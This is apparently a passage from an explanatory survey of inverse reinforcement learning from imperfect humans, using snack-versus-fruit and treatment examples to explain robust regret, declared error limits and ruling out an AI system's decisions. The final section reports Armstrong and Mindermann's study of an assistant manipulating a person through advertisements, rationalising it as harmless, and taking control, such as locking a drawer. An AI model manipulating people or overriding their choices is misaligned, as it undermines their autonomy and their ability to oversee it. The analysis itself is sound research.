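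Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses the rule to estimate how much better one policy is than another. If the difference is between 1 and 4, depending on the reward function, the robust estimate is the midpoint, 2.5, which can't be wrong by more than 1.5. They prove limits on how much data and how many steps the algorithm needs, but their experiment is only a proof of concept.

In the snack example, the loss is the regret from serving the wrong food. The snack is worth 2 more than the fruit tonight. The fruit's later health benefit is worth 0.61 if the person weighs the future in full, or 2.45 if they give it a quarter of its full weight. Suppose the observer counts the quarter weight as a mistake.

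| Explanation of the 80% | Regret from serving the snack | Regret from serving the fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Weighs later health in full, worth 0.61 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Gives later health a quarter of its weight, worth 2.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Serving the snack risks a regret of 0.45 and serving the fruit risks 1.39, so the snack is the robust choice. The observer can make this choice without finding out whether the person is short-sighted.

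If the observer adds the sign-reversed version of the explanation in which the person weighs later health in full, the rule no longer favours either food. The reversal negates all the rewards, so the fruit is better by 1.39, and choosing the snack now risks a regret of 1.39 as well. With two options, the regret from choosing one under R always equals the regret from choosing the other under −R, so the two worst cases are always equal if the observer includes the reversal of every explanation. The observer has to exclude the reversed explanations before the rule can give any guidance.

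Less strange explanations can also change the answer. If the person might give later health less than 18% of its weight, the benefit could be above 3.39. Serving the snack then risks more than 1.39, so the robust choice becomes the fruit. The rule doesn't use probabilities, so the most extreme explanation the observer won't exclude can determine the choice. An observer who assigns probabilities would serve the fruit only if they were more than 75% sure that the person gives later health a quarter of its weight. A 1% chance that the person acts against their own interests would hardly affect that observer's choice.

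The comparison also assumes that both explanations use the same unit of reward. Multiplying every reward in the short-sighted explanation by four, and reducing β to match, raises the regret from the snack to 1.82. Lazzati and Metelli restrict rewards to a fixed range, which limits this problem but does not establish which scale is right for a particular person.

### Declaring how large the mistakes can be

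The robust rule needs a feasible set, and the size of that set depends on the human model. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the detailed human model with a single number. They watch several imperfect people who share a reward function. For each person k, somebody declares a limit εₖ on how much value that person's mistakes can cost. A reward function stays in the set if

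(value of the best policy) − (value of person k's policy) ≤ εₖ for every k.

Rewards can't be negative and must add up to 1, so that the limits stay meaningful. Each limit then becomes a set of linear constraints, and standard linear programming can find reward functions that satisfy all of them.

Adding another person either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new person spends enough time on actions that nobody else took and has a low enough limit. For example, if the earlier people covered 20 combinations of state and action, and the new person spends 40% of their discounted time on other combinations, a limit below 0.4/20 = 0.02 is enough.

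Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues measure success by how much the truly best policy could lose under any reward function that remains. They prove two bounds on this loss. One is small if some mixture of the observed people is close to the best policy and has a low declared limit. The other requires that, for every badly wrong reward function, some person contradicts it and has a declared limit close to their actual loss. This second bound doesn't require anybody to be nearly optimal, so incompetent people can be informative if the observer knows almost exactly how incompetent they are.

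They also construct cases where two standard kinds of method stay wrong by a fixed amount while the first of these bounds shrinks towards zero. One kind uses a Boltzmann coefficient for each person, and the other ranks people by skill. Results from tests in grids and on fine-tuning language models agreed with the theory.

A declared limit on average loss does not determine which option is better. In the kitchen, a person who takes the snack on 80% of evenings loses 0.2D on average if the snack is better by D, and 0.8D if the fruit is better by D. With a limit of 0.1, the snack could be better by up to 0.5 or the fruit by up to 0.125. Lowering the limit narrows both ranges, but any limit above zero leaves both possible. Constant rewards, which value every option equally, also always stay in the set, so Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues add further steps to avoid these uninformative answers.

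The limits must also be high enough to keep the true reward function in the set. An observer who sees only behaviour can't check this, because how bad a person's mistakes are depends on what that person wants.

### Ruling out decisions when the goal is known

Bellot and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the observer knows the goal but not the beliefs. They keep a set of world models, each a complete account of what causes what. They assume that an AI system makes the decision that is best according to its own world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of decisions in the environment where the observer watched the system. They ask which decisions the observer can rule out in a new environment.

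In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and it is good in 40% of patients. The observer knows these results:

| | Good blood pressure, treatment works | Good blood pressure, treatment fails | Poor blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 20% of patients | 20% | 60% |
| Treatment B | 40% of patients | 0% | 60% |

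Suppose the system now has to treat people who also take a drug that gives everybody good blood pressure. The data show what happens to the 40% who would have had good blood pressure without the drug, but not how the other 60% would respond. Treatment A could therefore work for 20% to 80% of patients, and treatment B for 40% to 100%, so the advantage of B is between −40 and +80 percentage points. B has the better record, but the observer can't tell which treatment the system will consider better.

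By their Theorem 1, an observer with no other information about the patient can rule out a decision if and only if the lowest possible result of some alternative exceeds the highest possible result of that decision. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure to begin with, and the patients in that group for whom B worked made up 80% of all patients, compared with 30% for A. The ranges would be 80–90% for B and 30–40% for A, so the observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose A. When the ranges overlap, there are always two world models that fit everything observed but favour different decisions, so no other analysis of the same data could do better.

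This guarantee can be valuable if the excluded decision is the dangerous one. But it holds only if the system is optimal, and a person who sometimes chooses the worse treatment by mistake could still choose A. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether a system believes its own decisions are fair or harmful.

### When an assistant overrides somebody's preferences

An assistant that acts on a person's behalf can change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann define when such a change goes against what the person wants, using a pair (p, R) that fits the person's behaviour, where p is a model of how the person decides and R is a reward function. Given such a pair, an action overrides the person's preferences if it puts them in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret under R.

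The model gives each state an extra label for whether the assistant has manipulated the person. Without manipulation, the person acts rationally on some reward function. After manipulation, the person acts as if they had a different reward function, chosen by the assistant. The observer knows what the person does in both conditions.

Suppose, for example, that somebody takes the fruit every evening and values it at 1 more than the snack. An assistant then shows them a long series of advertisements, and from then on they take the snack every evening. Three pairs fit:

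| Explanation | Regret per evening after the advertisements | Override? |
|---|---|---|
| The person now wants the snack and chooses rationally | 0 | no |
| The person now wants the snack and no longer chooses rationally, but the advertisements happen to make them take it | 0 | no |
| The person still wants the fruit, and the advertisements make them take the snack | 1 | yes |

Only the combination of unchanged wants and continued rationality does not fit, because a rational person who still wanted the fruit would keep taking it. An assistant that adopts either of the first two explanations will conclude that it has done nothing wrong, and the record of evenings will contain no evidence against that conclusion.

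Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the definition also lacks a neutral starting point, so an assistant that fails to make somebody perfectly rational counts as overriding their preferences. They say that the formalism doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. Other researchers had argued that a robot shouldn't blindly obey an irrational person. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a robot that served such a person's preferences best would take control away from them.

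Suppose the person in the kitchen prefers the fruit by 1 but reaches into the nearer snack drawer on 80% of evenings. If an assistant leaves the kitchen alone, the person's average regret is 0.8 an evening, which could count as an override under the definition. Locking the snack drawer reduces the regret to zero, so the lock doesn't count as an override. If the person actually prefers the snack by 1, their average regret is only 0.2 an evening when the assistant leaves the kitchen alone, and 1 when it locks the drawer.
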